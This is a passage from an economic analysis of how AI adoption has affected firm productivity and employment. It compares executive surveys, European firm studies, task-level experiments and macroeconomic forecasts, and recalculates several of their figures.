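Some workers seem to have reached a similar view. Rogelberg cites a ManpowerGroup survey of nearly 14,000 workers in 19 countries, in which regular use of AI rose by 13% in 2025 while confidence in its usefulness fell by 18%. She also cites a Boston Consulting Group survey of 1,488 US workers. Those who used up to three AI tools reported higher productivity, but reported productivity fell among those who used four or more.

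On the other hand, firms keep adopting AI, with the Census rate rising from 17.3% to 24.6% between November 2025 and early October 2026 on an unchanged question. This suggests that many firms see some value in AI, though they may keep a cheap subscription even if it is worth little to them. The tools have also changed. In McKinsey's survey, the share of large organisations expanding their use of AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, rose from 27% to 40% in a year. Even if this explanation was right for 2023 to 2025, it may not hold for the next three years.

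### Why comparing users with non-users doesn't help

Testing these explanations by comparing firms that use AI with firms that don't can mislead, because more productive firms are more likely to adopt AI in the first place. In the UK data, a firm with twice another's value added per employee was about four percentage points more likely to use AI. Larger firms, higher-paying firms and firms with younger directors were also more likely to use it.

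Suppose 100 firms have sales of £120,000 per employee and 80 of them use AI, while another 100 firms have sales of £80,000 per employee and 60 of them use it. Even if AI has had no effect on any of these firms, average sales per employee are about £103,000 among the users and £93,000 among the others. The 10% gap arises because the firms with higher sales per employee are more likely to use AI.

Bonney and colleagues found that firms using AI more broadly performed better, but the same objection applies. *The effects of AI on Europe's productivity* (Colajanni, 2026), a study for the European chambers of commerce, also links adoption to higher labour productivity. Its fixed-effects regression removes differences that stay constant over time, but can't by itself rule out other changes, such as the arrival of a better manager who both buys AI and improves sales. UK firms whose productivity grew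 faster in 2025 were also more likely to use AI, but the causation could again run in either direction.

Executives avoid this problem if they compare their firm with how it would have been without AI, though they have to guess what that would be.

### What evidence would settle the question?

A company with many similar branches could run a much better test by randomly dividing them into three groups. It could give the first group an AI tool, give the second the tool and time to redesign their work, and leave the third as they were. It would then record hours of AI use, the time each task takes and sales per employee.

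| Result | Explanation it supports |
|---|---|
| Staff finish tasks faster with the tool but seldom use it | Light use |
| Staff use the tool often and finish tasks faster, but sales per employee don't change | Saved time that doesn't become sales |
| Only the branches that redesign their work sell more, perhaps after a dip | Slow reorganisation |
| Staff use the tool often but finish tasks no faster | Tools of little value |

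Different branches could give different results, because each explanation can be true of some firms. The company would also have to run the experiment for several years, since in the first year a branch that is slowly reorganising could look much like one where the tool is useless.

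## Do other measures of AI's effect on productivity agree?

Most other studies give figures larger than 0.29%, but they cover different periods, firms and outcomes. The closest comparison is a survey of US finance chiefs from the same winter. Their average gain for 2025 alone was 1.8% or 0.6%, depending on which of their answers one uses.

### The CFO Survey study

*Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) analyses answers from 748 US executives. Of these, 603 were members of the CFO Survey's regular panel, who answered between 11 November and 16 December 2025. The other 145 were Duke University alumni and finance executives linked to a professional body and the Nasdaq stock exchange, who answered by mid-January. The median firm had 118 employees. Brent Meyer co-wrote both this paper and *Firm Data on AI*.

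The executives estimated how much using AI had changed output per worker, revenue, the number of employees and other outcomes at their firm in 2025. They could choose "little to no change", an increase of 1 to 5%, 5.1 to 10% or more than 10%, or one of three matching decreases. Baslandze and colleagues counted the increases as about 3%, 7.5% and 15%, and left out anyone who was not sure.

They then calculated productivity in two ways:

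reported gain = change in output per worker due to AI

implied gain = change in revenue due to AI − change in number of employees due to AI

Suppose a finance chief selects 5.1 to 10% for output per worker, 1 to 5% for revenue and no change for number of employees. The reported productivity gain is 7.5%, but the gain implied by the revenue and employment answers is 3%.

| Average gain from AI | 2025 | Expected for 2026 |
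|---|---|---|
| Reported | 1.8% | 3.0% |
| Implied | 0.6% | 1.8% |

Baslandze and colleagues compare the gap to Solow's puzzle about computers. They think it probably reflects delayed revenue and quality improvements that customers haven't yet paid for. In all four broad sectors they studied, the reported gain for 2025 was close to the implied gain for 2026, as one would expect if revenue lags by a year. But the 2026 figures are forecasts, so they show only that executives expected the revenue to come.

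The abstract calls the implied gains "measured", which is a slight overstatement. Both figures come from boxes that the same executives ticked in the same questionnaire, not from company accounts.

The two answers are also hard to reconcile if both are about sales. The executives saw almost no change in headcount from AI in 2025. If the same number of people each produced 1.8% more, total output would also rise 1.8%, yet revenue rose by only about 0.6%. The gap must come from lower prices, better quality at the same price, work that nobody outside the firm buys (such as faster internal reports), or exaggeration.

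### Why the two surveys of US executives differ

Yotzov and colleagues surveyed about 1,000 US executives in the same November. Baslandze and colleagues say the two surveys' findings "generally corroborate" each other where they overlap. That is a fair description of the employment findings, but the productivity averages differ widely.

| | Yotzov and colleagues, US panel | Baslandze and colleagues |
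|---|---|---|
| Period | Past three years | 2025 |
| Question | Volume of sales per employee | Output per worker; revenue; number of employees |
| Possible answers | Five | Seven, plus "not sure" |
| Value of the smallest gain | 2.5% | 3% |
| Value of the largest gain | 7.5% | 15% |
| Average | 0.24% | 1.8% reported, 0.6% implied |

The longer period makes the disagreement worse. A three-year total includes 2025, so it should be at least as large as the gain for 2025 alone, unless AI reduced productivity over 2023 and 2024.

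The assigned values explain only part of the gap. If few firms reported losses, the published average and spread imply that using Yotzov and colleagues' values would at most lower the reported gain from 1.8% to about 1.4%. Weighting and unsure executives also explain little of the gap. When Baslandze and colleagues weighted their sample to match the US economy, the reported gain fell to 1.7% and the implied gain stayed at 0.6%. Of the 748 executives, 699 gave a usable answer on output per worker, and counting the other 49 as zero would also lower the average to 1.7%.

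The wording of the question best explains why the surveys differ. At least a quarter of the executives in the CFO Survey study reported a gain of 1% or more in output per worker in a single year. In the US panel, only 9% reported any effect on sales per employee, up or down, in three years. But when Baslandze and colleagues calculated productivity from revenue and headcount, the share of firms with a gain fell to between about 10% and 25%, much closer to the US panel's 9%. Executives seem to think about how fast people work when asked about output, and about the company's accounts when asked about sales.

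That supports the view that *Firm Data on AI* recorded gains that had reached sales and missed many that hadn't. It doesn't show that the missed gains were large, because the 1.8% figure is itself an impression.

A smaller gap remains between the implied 0.6% and the 0.24%. Higher assigned values account for some of it, and price rises may too, since revenue includes them. The context of the questions may also have contributed. The CFO Survey study asked about these outcomes in questions 8 and 9 of a questionnaire about AI, so its respondents had probably spent several minutes thinking about how their firm used AI, whereas the other panel's members were asked about it in a regular business survey.

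Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues list *AI, productivity, and work* as forthcoming in a finance journal. The averages are unchanged in the May revision, which uses 734 answers.

### What happens to European firms that adopt AI?

A study of European firms, *AI adoption, productivity and employment* (Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2026), estimates a much larger effect, with AI adoption raising a firm's labour productivity by 4%. It uses survey answers and company data for more than 12,000 non-financial firms in the European Union and the US.

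Better firms adopt AI more often, so to avoid the resulting bias, Aldasoro and colleagues used AI adoption by US firms to predict adoption by European ones. They matched each EU firm with US firms similar in sector, size, investment intensity and other characteristics, according to Slashdot's *Study of 12,000 EU Firms Finds AI's Productivity Gains Are Real*. They then used the share of those US firms that had adopted AI to measure the EU firm's exposure to it. An unusually good manager may lead a Portuguese furniture maker to adopt AI, but doesn't affect whether furniture makers in Ohio do.

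In its simplest form, the calculation is:

effect of adoption = difference in productivity between high- and low-exposure firms ÷ difference in their adoption rates

Suppose 35% of the high-exposure firms use AI and 25% of the low-exposure firms do, and productivity is 0.4% higher in the high-exposure group. If the extra adoption is the only reason for the difference, the effect on a firm that adopts is 0.4 ÷ 0.10, or 4%. (These inputs are invented.)

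The method fails if something else raises productivity in the same kinds of firm on both sides of the Atlantic. Software companies, for example, may adopt AI early and also face fast-growing demand. If half of the 0.4% in the earlier example came from demand, the true effect of adoption would be 2% rather than 4%, so the division would turn an error of 0.2 percentage points into one of 2 points.

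The 4% applies to firms that adopt, and the average over all firms is lower:

average over all firms = effect on adopters × share of firms that adopt

Slashdot reports that 45% of large firms and 24% of small ones have adopted AI. If AI raised productivity by 4% at every firm that adopted it, average productivity would rise by 1.8% among large firms and about 1% among small ones. The actual increase among small firms is probably lower, because Aldasoro and colleagues found that the gains were concentrated in medium and large firms.

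When few firms use AI, their gains add little to average productivity. Only about 10% of Italian firms used AI in 2024, according to *The economic impact of artificial intelligence* (Ropele and Tagliabracci, 2026), so a 4% gain for adopters there would raise the average by only 0.4%. The paper also finds that adoption raises productivity. It compares productivity changes at firms that adopted AI with those at firms that didn't, which measures the effect of adoption if productivity in the two groups would otherwise have changed in the same way.

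*AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) compares revenue per employee at large American companies with different levels of AI adoption from 2016 to 2025, and finds that it isn't consistently higher at firms that use AI more. This simple comparison can't rule out a productivity gain from AI. Outside the technology sector, less productive firms may have been more eager to try AI, which would hide any benefit.

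### How a 15% gain on a task becomes a fraction of a percent

Experiments on individual tasks show the largest gains. In a 2023 experiment, the economists Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang gave 453 professionals short writing assignments and let half of them use ChatGPT. Those with access took 40% less time, and graders rated their work 18% higher. Taking 40% less time means producing 67% more per hour (1 ÷ 0.6).

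Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied 5,172 customer-support agents on the job as their employer introduced an AI assistant that suggested replies. Agents with the assistant resolved 15% more problems per hour on average. Less experienced agents improved most, while the best agents became slightly faster but the quality of their work fell slightly.

In trials at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company, Cui and colleagues (2025) randomly gave some of 4,867 software developers an AI coding assistant, and estimated that it raised the number of tasks they completed by 26%. That estimate has a wide margin of error, and a completed task may be a large feature or a small correction. The tools tested are now several years old, so newer ones may help more.

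None of these results describes a whole firm. To get from a task to a firm, one has to multiply:

firm's gain ≈ gain on the task × share of working time spent on it × share of staff who do it × share of the saving that reaches sales or headcount

Suppose a retailer with 200 employees gives the 20 who answer customers' questions an AI assistant as good as the one Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied.

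| Step | Gain |
|---|---|
| Questions answered per hour | 15% |
| Agents spend 70% of their time answering questions | 10.5% per agent |
| Agents are 10% of the staff | 1.05% across the firm |
| A third of the saving leads to fewer staff or more sales | 0.35% |

The last step is a guess, because the retailer may not use the saved time to increase sales or cut payroll. Even if it used all of that time this way, its gain would be about 1%.

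So a 15% gain in an experiment is compatible with a 0.35% gain at a firm that uses the tool successfully, and with an executive who reports "no impact". The shares and the gain would both be much higher at a company made up entirely of support agents or programmers. This fits the UK results, in which information and communications firms reported the largest gains.

### Does AI explain faster US productivity growth?

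US productivity has been growing quite fast. Output per hour in businesses outside farming rose at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026). That figure will probably be revised up, because it predates a new, higher estimate of growth in the whole economy, reported in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Brown, 2026).

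Quarterly rates fluctuate, however. The rate was only 1.4% in the previous quarter, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). Year-over-year growth is steadier, at 2.2% in the second quarter and 2.1% in the third, according to the Bureau's *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*.

CME Group puts annual productivity growth at 2.0% in 2023, 3.0% in 2024 and 2.2% in 2025, which compounds to about 7.4% over roughly the three years that the executives considered. Growth averaged about 1.5% a year in the business cycle from 2007 to 2019. At that rate, productivity would have risen 4.6% over three years, so the pickup added about 2.8 percentage points.

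In January 2026, The Standard's *US third quarter productivity rises at fastest pace in two years* linked a strong quarter to heavy business investment in AI. But building data centres adds to GDP as soon as companies pay for the construction and equipment, even if using AI has not made any office worker faster. Baslandze and colleagues point out that a few large technology firms do most of this building, while the typical firm rents AI through subscriptions.

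Other economists explain the figures without mentioning AI. In Marketplace's *What continued productivity growth might say about this economy* (2026), Matthew Martin of Oxford Economics points to strong output, weak hiring and slow labour force growth. This describes the figures more than it explains them, because something must have let firms produce more with so few extra hours. That could be AI, other equipment, better management or a more experienced workforce.

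The timing of productivity growth doesn't especially suggest that AI caused it. Productivity grew fastest in 2024 and has grown more slowly since, while the number of firms using AI kept rising. The timing isn't decisive evidence, because other influences on productivity changed too.

The surveys give very different answers about AI's share:

| Estimate | AI's contribution | Total US growth | Left for everything else |
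|---|---|---|---|
| Yotzov and colleagues, three years | 0.24% | 7.4% | about 7.1% |
| Baslandze and colleagues, implied, 2025 | 0.6% | 2.2% | 1.6% |
| Baslandze and colleagues, reported, 2025 | 1.8% | 2.2% | 0.4% |

The last row is hard to believe, because if AI had added 1.8% to output per hour in 2025, everything else would have added only 0.4%, about a quarter of its usual contribution before the pandemic. The implied 0.6% fits much better and would account for nearly all of that year's pickup in productivity growth. But this fit is weak evidence, because Baslandze and colleagues found that the gains were associated with developing products and reaching customers, and a firm that wins customers from a rival raises its own sales without raising the country's total.

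The survey results from Yotzov and colleagues imply that AI explains less than a tenth of the three-year pickup in productivity. National statistics are too imprecise to rule that out. When the Bureau of Labor Statistics revised hours worked in early 2026, its estimate of average annual productivity growth since the pandemic began rose from 2.0% to 2.2%. That 0.2-point revision is more than twice the 0.08% a year that US executives attributed to AI.

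### What economists forecast for the whole economy

Forecasts of AI's effect on the economy use much the same multiplication as the retailer example. Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate at MIT, estimated that AI would profitably change tasks worth about 4.6% of the US economy within ten years. The experiments by Noy and Zhang and by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond gave him an average saving of 27% in labour costs, or about 14.4% of a task's total cost. Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives 0.66%, his upper estimate of AI's effect on productivity over the decade.

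Acemoglu's estimate of 0.66% over ten years is a gain in total factor productivity, the output that a given amount of labour and equipment can produce. Labour productivity usually rises by more, because firms respond by investing in more equipment per worker. In the standard model, the gain in labour productivity equals the gain in total factor productivity divided by labour's share of income. With a share of 0.7, Acemoglu's estimate becomes about 0.94% over ten years, or 0.09% a year.

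In 2023, Joseph Briggs and Devesh Kodnani of Goldman Sachs estimated that generative AI could replace up to a quarter of current work in the US and Europe, and raise US labour productivity growth by about 1.5 percentage points a year for ten years. That would add about 16% over the decade, some 17 times Acemoglu's figure. Most of the difference comes from how many tasks AI changes and how quickly. Aghion and Bunel's 2024 estimates fall between the two, ranging from 0.07 to 1.24 percentage points a year for total factor productivity, according to Baslandze and colleagues.

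The executives' average gain of about 0.1% a year almost exactly matches the yearly average of Acemoglu's ten-year estimate. The match is only weak support for his estimate, because the gains aren't expected to arrive evenly over the ten years and the executives also counted robots and older kinds of AI. The survey doesn't refute Briggs and Kodnani's estimate either, because their ten years start only once businesses have widely adopted AI. Firms whose staff use it for an hour or two a week have arguably not reached that point.

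### Which estimates conflict?

The table compares the estimates. Where possible, the last column converts them to an average over all firms or the whole economy.

| Source | Estimate | Period | Population | Outcome | Average over everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yotzov and colleagues | 0.29% | Three years to winter 2025–26 | Firms in four countries | Sales volume per employee | 0.1% a year |
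| Yotzov and colleagues, US only | 0.24% | Three years to November 2025 | US firms | Sales volume per employee | 0.08% a year |
| Baslandze and colleagues, reported | 1.8% | 2025 | US firms | Output per worker | 1.8% a year |
| Baslandze and colleagues, implied | 0.6% | 2025 | US firms | Revenue per employee | 0.6% a year |
| Aldasoro and colleagues | 4% | Short run | EU firms that adopt AI | Labour productivity | About 1–1.8% in total |
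| Noy and Zhang | 40% less time | One session | Professionals | Time per writing task | – |
| Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond | 15% | Months after introduction | Support agents | Problems resolved per hour | – |
| Cui and colleagues | 26% | Length of the trials | Software developers | Tasks completed | – |
| Acemoglu | Up to 0.66% | Ten years | US economy | Total factor productivity | Up to 0.07% a year |
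| Aghion and Bunel | 0.07–1.24 points a year | Ten years | Whole economy | Total factor productivity | 0.07–1.24% a year |
| Briggs and Kodnani | 1.5 points a year | Ten years after wide adoption | US economy | Labour productivity | 1.5% a year |
| Bureau of Labor Statistics | 2.1% | Year to third quarter of 2026 | US businesses outside farming | Output per hour, all causes | 2.1% a year |

The task experiments are consistent with the survey, because a large gain on a few tasks can easily be a small gain for the whole firm. The 1.8% and the 0.24% from US executives are mostly answers to different questions. The implied 0.6% conflicts with the 0.24%, since both are about sales per employee, but differences in assigned values, prices and prompting could explain much of the gap.

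The European estimate is the hardest to reconcile with the survey. Germany is the only EU country surveyed, and its executives reported an average gain of 0.24%. Even if all of that came from the 65% of German firms that use AI, those firms would have gained an average of only 0.37%, about a tenth of what Aldasoro and colleagues found.

Executives may have overlooked part of a 4% gain, because a firm's sales vary so much from year to year. But the gain is more than twice the 1.8% ceiling for light use of chatbots, so such use can't explain most of it. Aldasoro and colleagues stress that firms gained most when they also invested in software, data and training, and they attribute the gains to capital deepening, meaning more equipment and software per worker. An executive who bought a new database, retrained the staff and added an AI tool might credit the tool with very little, while under the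 European method the gain from the whole package would count as the effect of adopting AI.

In the American evidence, by contrast, Baslandze and colleagues attribute only about 15% of their implied gain to extra capital per worker, because most firms rent their AI. If European adopters invested much more heavily than American firms, the 4% estimate could be right for them but not apply to a firm that has only bought a few subscriptions. Otherwise, the estimate is probably too high.

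## What did executives expect next, and what have later surveys shown?

Executives expected AI to have much larger effects over the next three years than over the last three. On average, they predicted that it would raise productivity by 1.4%, cut employment by 0.7% and raise output by 0.8%. These forecasts run to the winter of 2028–29, so it is too early to test them. But the Bank of England has since published new answers from UK executives, who now put the past productivity gain at about 0.5%, up from 0.29%.

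### What each country expected

| Expected effect over three years | Productivity | Employment | Implied output |
|---|---|---|---|
| US | +2.25% | −1.19% | +1.06% |
| UK | +1.86% | −1.36% | +0.50% |
| Germany | +0.87% | −0.06% | +0.81% |
| Australia | +0.92% | +0.05% | +0.96% |
| All four | +1.44% | −0.68% | +0.76% |

Most executives still expected AI to have no effect, with 60% predicting none on productivity and 63% none on employment. Another 18% expected AI to reduce their workforce slightly and 8% expected a large reduction, which leaves about 11% who expected it to add jobs.

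The expected productivity gain is five times the realised one mainly because many more executives expected to see an effect. While 11% reported a past effect, 40% expected a future one. The average effect among them rises less, from about 2.6% to 3.6% (1.44 ÷ 0.40). Most of these firms already use AI. Yotzov and colleagues report that 75% of firms expected to use it within three years, six percentage points more than at the time of the survey. The forecast therefore depends on firms getting more out of the AI they already have, or replacing it with something better.

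The 1.44% figure also depends heavily on the value assigned to a large gain, which is 7.5%. The 12% of firms that expected a large gain account for 0.9 of the 1.44 percentage points. If their gains averaged 15% instead, the total would be about 2.3%.

German and Australian executives expected almost no change in employment, which Yotzov and colleagues suggest may be due to more regulated labour markets. That is plausible for Germany, where executives expected small changes in either direction. It fits Australia less well, because many executives there did expect a change in their workforce, with 16% expecting AI to cut jobs and 16% expecting it to add them.

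In the UK, information and communications firms expected the largest productivity gain, at 2.8%. Wholesalers and retailers expected the largest job losses, at 2.0%, although they had seen almost no effect from AI so far. Larger firms also expected greater job losses, by about half a percentage point for every tenfold difference in number of employees, after allowing for industry and other characteristics.

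UK firms that expected their overall workforce to grow quickly predicted smaller job losses from AI. This may be because executives had included AI's effects in their general hiring plans. But some who expected their workforce to shrink anyway may have attributed part of the decline to AI, in which case the forecast overstates AI's effect on jobs.

### How the output forecast was calculated

Yotzov and colleagues calculated the forecast 0.76% rise in output themselves, by adding executives' forecasts of a 1.44% rise in productivity and a 0.68% fall in employment. They had calculated past effects on output the same way. Adding works because output here is sales per employee multiplied by the number of employees, and when two numbers change by small percentages, their product changes by roughly the sum of those percentages. The exact calculation, 1.0144 × 0.9932, gives a rise of 0.75%.

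In the UK, nearly three-quarters of the expected gain in productivity, measured as sales per employee, comes from having fewer employees (1.36 ÷ 1.86). The share is just over half in the US and about 7% in Germany.

The method works only if executives' answers about productivity and employment are consistent, and some may not be. UK hotels and restaurants expected AI to raise productivity by 1.2% and cut employment by 1.8%, which implies that it would reduce their sales by 0.6%. Few owners would adopt technology that they expected to reduce sales. More likely, some predicted job cuts without working out the effect on sales per employee. A restaurant that serves the same number of meals with 7% fewer staff raises its sales per employee by 7.5%, but its owner might tick "large negative" for jobs and only "small positive" for productivity.

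### Would AI cost 1.75 million jobs?

Yotzov and colleagues say the employment forecast is equivalent to about 1.75 million fewer jobs across the four countries by 2028, or 0.7% of 250 million jobs.

The 0.7% figure weights countries by their number of responses, so the US counts for only about a sixth of it, although it has roughly 63% of the four countries' workers. To estimate a total number of jobs, it makes more sense to apply each country's forecast to its own workforce. The table does this using rounded official employment totals for late 2025. These recalculated results do not appear in the paper.

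| Country | People in work | Expected effect | Change in jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| US | 163 million | −1.19% | −1,940,000 |
| UK | 34 million | −1.36% | −460,000 |
| Germany | 46 million | −0.06% | −30,000 |
| Australia | 15 million | +0.05% | +10,000 |
| Total | 258 million | −0.94% | about −2.4 million |

The executives' forecasts therefore imply about 2.4 million fewer jobs, over a third more than the published figure. The same weights raise the productivity forecast from 1.4% to about 1.9%.

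Four-fifths of the 2.4 million depends on the answers of about 1,000 American executives. Sampling error alone could move the US figure by at least 200,000 jobs in either direction. The total is also based on applying the forecast to every kind of employer, but the US panel covers no government bodies or farms, according to the Atlanta Fed's *Survey of Business Uncertainty* page. Leaving out the roughly 23 million Americans who work for government would reduce the total to about 2.1 million.

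Either number means fewer jobs than there would have been without AI, so employment could still rise over the three years if the economy grew. Not every lost job would mean a redundancy. Yotzov and colleagues asked some UK executives how they would make the reductions, and the executives expected about two-thirds of the total to come from hiring fewer people. The researchers put this question to only a sixth of the UK sample, and only to those who expected cuts, so perhaps 100 firms answered.

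### What the jobs forecast leaves out

The forecast, like the figures for the past, leaves out new firms, including any that AI makes possible. For example, an entrepreneur who can do the bookkeeping and marketing with AI may open a shop that would otherwise have cost too much to run.

Yotzov and colleagues also point out that they did not ask about the effects of higher real incomes. Suppose a supermarket chain uses AI to manage its stock, employs 1,000 fewer people and cuts its prices. Its customers spend some of the savings on haircuts and restaurant meals, so hairdressers and restaurants hire more staff. The supermarket's finance chief would report the 1,000 lost jobs, but a hair salon owner would have no reason to predict the extra customers or credit them to AI.

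Competition can bias the total in the other direction. If AI helps one insurer win customers from another, the first may expect to hire while the second doesn't expect the loss. The survey total would then include the first insurer's new jobs but not the jobs lost at the second.

The forecast is still useful despite these omissions, because executives decide how many people their firms hire. Their plans are good evidence of where existing employers intend to cut back, but much weaker evidence about total employment or unemployment.

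### Employees expected AI to add jobs

US employees answered the same questions in the Survey of Working Arrangements and Attitudes, a monthly survey of US residents aged 20 to 64. Unlike the executives, they expected AI to increase employment at their own workplace.

| Expected effect over three years | US executives | US employees |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity | +2.25% | about +0.9% |
| Employment | −1.19% | about +0.5% |
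| Implied output | +1.06% | about +1.4% |

At a firm with 1,000 staff, the executives' average forecast would mean 12 fewer jobs, and the employees' would mean about five more. The two groups disagree more about how many people the firm will employ than about how much it will sell.

The employee figures closely match the Australian ones in the paper's closing table, which could be a coincidence or a copying error. Both columns show a past productivity gain of 0.49% and an expected gain of 0.92%, and the past employment effects differ by only 0.01 percentage points. The employees' forecasts are probably sound, because the paper's text separately gives them as roughly 0.9% for productivity and 0.5% for employment. Their past productivity gain of 0.49% is less certain, because the text mentions only a "moderately positive impact".

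Executives probably know more about future headcount because they set the hiring budget. An employee may hear about planned redundancies but is unlikely to notice a decision not to replace people who leave. The US executive panel also excludes government, while Yotzov and colleagues describe the employee sample as wage and salary workers, which could include a teacher or a council clerk. This difference in samples may explain part of the gap between the two groups' forecasts, but probably not why the forecasts have opposite signs.

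### How UK answers have changed

The UK is the only country with results from more than two dates. Its executives answered the AI questions first between February and April 2025 and again the following winter. The third set of answers appears in the Bank of England's *Monetary Policy Report* (2026), published on 5 November.

*Half a per cent in three years* (Heaton, 2026), a commentary by a Sheffield technology adviser, quotes the Bank's main results. Members of the Decision Maker Panel estimated that AI had raised productivity by around 0.5% over the past three years and expected it to add about 0.9 percentage points a year over the next three.

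| UK executives' answers | Early 2025 | Winter 2025–26 | November 2026 report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Productivity, past three years | – | +0.29% | about +0.5% |
| Employment, past three years | – | −0.14% | close to zero |
| Productivity, next three years | +1.5% | +1.9% | about +2.7% |
| Employment, next three years | −0.8% | −1.4% | about −1.4% |
| Implied output, next three years | +0.7% | +0.5% | about +1.4% |

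The 2.7% is 0.9 points a year over three years. The last two figures in the right-hand column are based on another passage from the Bank's report, quoted in *The Central Bank Measured Me And Found Me Underwhelming* (Hermes, 2026), an AI-written blog post. The Bank describes the gain as "split roughly equally" between faster output growth and slower employment growth, so each half is about 1.4%.

During 2025, executives raised their forecast for productivity by 0.4 points and for job losses by 0.6 points, so all of the extra productivity would come from employing fewer people. In 2026, they raised the productivity forecast by another 0.8 points and barely changed the one for job losses. If "roughly equally" is close to exact, UK executives have become more hopeful that AI will help them sell more, and no more pessimistic about jobs.

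According to Heaton, the Bank's Agents, its regional staff who talk to businesses, hear that AI is making firms less likely to hire or to replace people who leave. This is consistent with UK executives' plans to make most of their cuts by hiring fewer people. Yet executives report almost no effect on employment so far. The reduction may still be too small to show up in headcount, or executives may not count a vacancy they never advertised as a lost job.

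Other causes also make the hiring evidence hard to interpret. The Bank of England attributes most of the recent pickup in UK productivity to firms that kept spare staff in 2022 and 2023, when recruitment was difficult, but have since stopped doing so. Higher minimum wages and employers' National Insurance contributions, a payroll tax, have also reduced lower-paid employment. A firm under all these pressures could easily overstate or understate AI's role in a hiring freeze. The Bank reports that the labour market as a whole has shown signs of stabilising since July, which does not suggest sudden, large job losses from AI.

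### Why did the past gain rise from 0.29% to 0.5%?

Chance is unlikely to explain the whole increase. The two UK figures differ by 0.21 percentage points, and if each comes from about 1,900 equally weighted answers, the margin of error on that difference is roughly 0.08 points. But weighting by employment widens the margin, perhaps to double that size, and "around 0.5%" could mean 0.45%, which would make the difference smaller, so sampling error can't be ruled out completely.

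The later answers also cover a later three years. This matters only if AI did more in the months that entered the period than in the months that dropped out:

change in three-year gain = gain in months added − gain in months dropped

In their June slides, Yotzov and colleagues scheduled the next round of surveys for May to July 2026. If the Bank's figure comes from that round, the period it covers moved forward by about six months. It dropped the first half of 2023, when few firms could have gained much from a newly released chatbot, and added the first half of 2026. Taken literally, the answers then imply that AI added at least 0.2% in those six months, or about 0.4% a year. That is four times the average pace that UK executives reported for the previous three years, but slower than the 0.6% a year they had forecast that winter. Nobody expected the gains to arrive evenly, however.

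But the five-answer scale can exaggerate a change like this. If firms employing about 8% of the workforce moved from "no impact" to "small positive", the average would rise by 0.21 points, because each firm's assigned value would jump from zero to 2.5%. Some of those firms' actual gains may have risen only from 0.9% to 1.1%, just enough for their executives to consider them worth reporting. Executives had also been using AI more themselves, which may have made them more likely to notice gains that already existed.

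Industry statistics provide a check that doesn't depend on executives' opinions. In an August post on the Bank of England's staff blog, *Is artificial intelligence making us more productive?*, Batten (2026) found some indication in UK industry data that AI was contributing to productivity growth. But Heaton quotes the Bank as finding that productivity in information and communications, one of the industries most exposed to AI, "has not risen above pre-Covid averages". Both findings are consistent with a real but modest increase in AI's effect, and the Bank itself describes a "modest AI-driven rise" in productivity growth.

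The Bank could narrow the possible explanations by publishing how many firms chose each answer in the two surveys and by tracking the firms that took part in both. If the increase came mostly from firms that had just adopted AI or greatly expanded their use of it, a larger effect would be the likely explanation. If it came from firms whose use had hardly changed, their executives had probably just become more willing to choose a different answer.

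### Have the other countries reported new results?

Yotzov and colleagues planned to repeat the surveys every six months from 2026 and to add Canada, Mexico, South Africa and South Korea. But by early December 2026, no new results comparable to the UK's seem to have appeared for the US, Germany or Australia. The Atlanta Fed's page lists monthly reports from its panel up to October but no new findings on AI. It doesn't list *Firm Data on AI* either, so a repeat survey may have taken place without its results appearing there.

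S&P Global's purchasing managers' surveys suggest that job losses from AI have become somewhat more common than job gains. The surveys cover orders, output and staffing at businesses around the world, and S&P Global added questions about AI. The share of private-sector firms reporting job losses from AI over the previous 12 months was five percentage points higher than the share reporting gains. In the four-country survey, losses and gains roughly cancelled out.

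The five-point difference is in the share of firms, not the number of jobs. If all firms were the same size and each reported loss or gain were 2.5% of a firm's workforce, AI would have reduced employment by about 0.13% in a year. That is a larger effect than the four-country average of zero over three years, but about half the yearly decline that the executives had forecast.
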